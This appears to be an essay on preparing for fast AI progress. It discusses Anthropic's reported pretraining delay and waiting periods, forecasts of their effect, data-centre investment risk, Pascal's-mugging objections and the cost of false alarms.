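Rehearsing is one of the cheapest ways to prepare. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption from AI and identified the plans and capabilities they would need beforehand. The games show what participants thought would help, which may differ from what would work.

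A government cannot keep every option open, however, because racing for dominance gives rivals a reason to race too, which makes a later agreement harder to reach. Clark thinks current US policy mostly resembles the acceleration strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. A government can also use "keeping options open" as an excuse never to choose, unless it says in advance what evidence would settle the choice.

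### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons: the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

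The company can cancel this insurance at any time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research, including much of the work that leads to better AI, continues during the six weeks.

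Both descriptions can be right. A six-week delay could take away a good part of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while hardly changing when powerful AI arrives. The delay's main benefit may also be something the model doesn't measure. If the extra time prevents someone from stealing the finished AI model, the delay was worthwhile even if the next breakthrough comes on the same day it would have otherwise.

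Outsiders can't easily judge this. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a pretence like that.

Anthropic is also trying a rule that is closer to a trigger. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve later models. The effect grows automatically if progress speeds up. Researchers would be without their best tool about 4% of the time if Anthropic trained one such model a year, and nearly half the time if it trained one a month.

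Lifland's group estimates that this rule, if kept throughout a rapid take-off, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The group's model estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these delay estimates are medians of wide ranges, and the group already expects very rapid progress. If AI research speeds itself up less than they think, there will be less acceleration for the rule to slow.

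Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much precaution to take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

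Competition complicates the decision rule because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. With those numbers, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. But any company that believes it is the most careful can make the same argument, so it is a more convincing reason for common rules than for any one company to continue.

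### Data centres as a bet

The largest cloud companies are making the biggest current bet on fast AI growth. They plan to raise their investment to $500 billion above its 2026 level, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). If investors want a 10% annual return and the equipment lasts five years, each $500 billion has to bring in about $132 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity and other running costs. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue passed $100 billion in July.

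This investment could pay off without an intelligence explosion, for example if demand for AI grows quickly for several years and then levels off. If competition or more efficient software makes computing cheap, it could lose money even while AI improves faster than anyone expected.

If the bet fails, others will share the losses. Macroeconomists in the survey thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession, though their most common answer was that the recession would begin in 2029 or later. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, alone accounts for about $700 billion in corporate commitments, according to Econbrowser, which cites the figure in connection with "circular financing", in which suppliers help fund their own customers.

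The fibre boom suggests watching what final customers pay for AI, which is closer to a measure of traffic than chip orders are. Chip orders measure capacity, as UUNET's figures did, and circular financing can raise them without raising use. Waiting for demand to catch up would be more expensive this time, because chips become outdated much faster than fibre.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Critics of this reasoning point out that a large enough loss can justify any expense, however unlikely the loss. If a disaster would destroy a million years' worth of output, a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected loss of one year's output. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something so vast that you should apparently hand over your wallet even though you are almost certain he is lying.

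Some estimates of how much to spend on AI risk are very high. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that even with the 1% risks it associates with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic of such dangers, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a lower estimate by the economist Charles Jones, that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk.

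The 10% figure is the most that society should pay to remove the risk completely. The decision rule counts only the loss that preparation averts. If the available measures removed a tenth of the risk, a reasonable maximum would be closer to 1% of consumption, and if nobody knew how to spend the money usefully, the maximum would be zero. Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance and would destroy 100 years' worth of output, and a programme would reduce the loss by 1%. The programme is then worth 0.01% of a year's output, a large but limited sum for a government.

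This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can make up the effectiveness of a programme as easily as the size of a disaster. A planner should therefore ask for evidence that the danger has a plausible mechanism and that the measure would reduce it. A programme with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe might also have a similar chance of causing one, for example by concentrating power in a government that later abuses it.

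The objection applies to less of the case for AI than it first seems to, because the estimates in dispute are mostly between 1% and 50%, and people routinely insure against less likely events. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with the sceptics but argues that none of their arguments is decisive. He concludes that the chance the sceptics are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

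### What false alarms cost

False alarms make people less willing to respond to the next warning. In the statistical example with a 5% base rate, about 70% of alarms were false. Suppose each false alarm makes a tenth of the people who still respond stop doing so. After three false alarms, 73% still respond. If protection falls in proportion, preparation prevents 36% of the loss instead of 50%, and the break-even probability rises from 5% to about 7%.

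In this example, lost credibility reduces the value of preparing but doesn't eliminate it. It is a stronger argument against highly public, expensive alarms. A government that tells people to leave their professions because of AI will find it hard to repeat the advice if nothing happens. But it can improve unemployment insurance and repair security flaws without predicting an acceleration. False alarms also damage credibility less if officials publish the expected rate of them when they set the threshold for a trigger.

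False reassurance also damages credibility. Williams notes that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. The IEA's critics still bring up its old solar projections years after it began to correct them.

### Preparing for fast but steady progress

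Noah Smith thinks the debate over an intelligence explosion distracts from more useful questions. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he reviews evidence from both sides, including METR's assessment of Anthropic and a study by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in which each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. He concludes that fast but steady progress already calls for most of the same preparation as an explosion would.

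If AI systems' time horizon keeps doubling every four months, with no further acceleration, it will grow 64-fold in two years. A regulator that needs two years to hire and train inspectors will face very different AI systems by the time the inspectors start work. Better software security, tests of dangerous abilities and help for people who lose their jobs would all be useful in that case.

The decision rule gives the same answer. Suppose steady progress has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 10% of output, half the loss in the original example. If preparation again averts half of the loss, preparing saves an expected 2.5% of output and costs 0.5%. The country should prepare even if it puts the chance of an explosion at zero.

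Williams reaches a similar view by starting from the sceptics' arguments. He finds that the best of them are about how fast and how far AI will go, not about its direction.

Speed still affects how a government should prepare. Under steady progress, it can try a policy, study the results for a year and improve it. In an explosion, when several years of advances arrive in a few months, it would have to rely on the laws, staff and agreements it already had. A six-month safety test, which would only be inconvenient under steady progress, would then finish too late to be useful.

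The value of a few measures also depends on the feedback loop. Limits on using new models for AI research would delay companies' work and useful products, and their main benefit would be to slow a loop that may never become self-sustaining. Unlike the case for fixing software flaws, the case for a 60-day waiting period therefore depends on probabilities that forecasters dispute.
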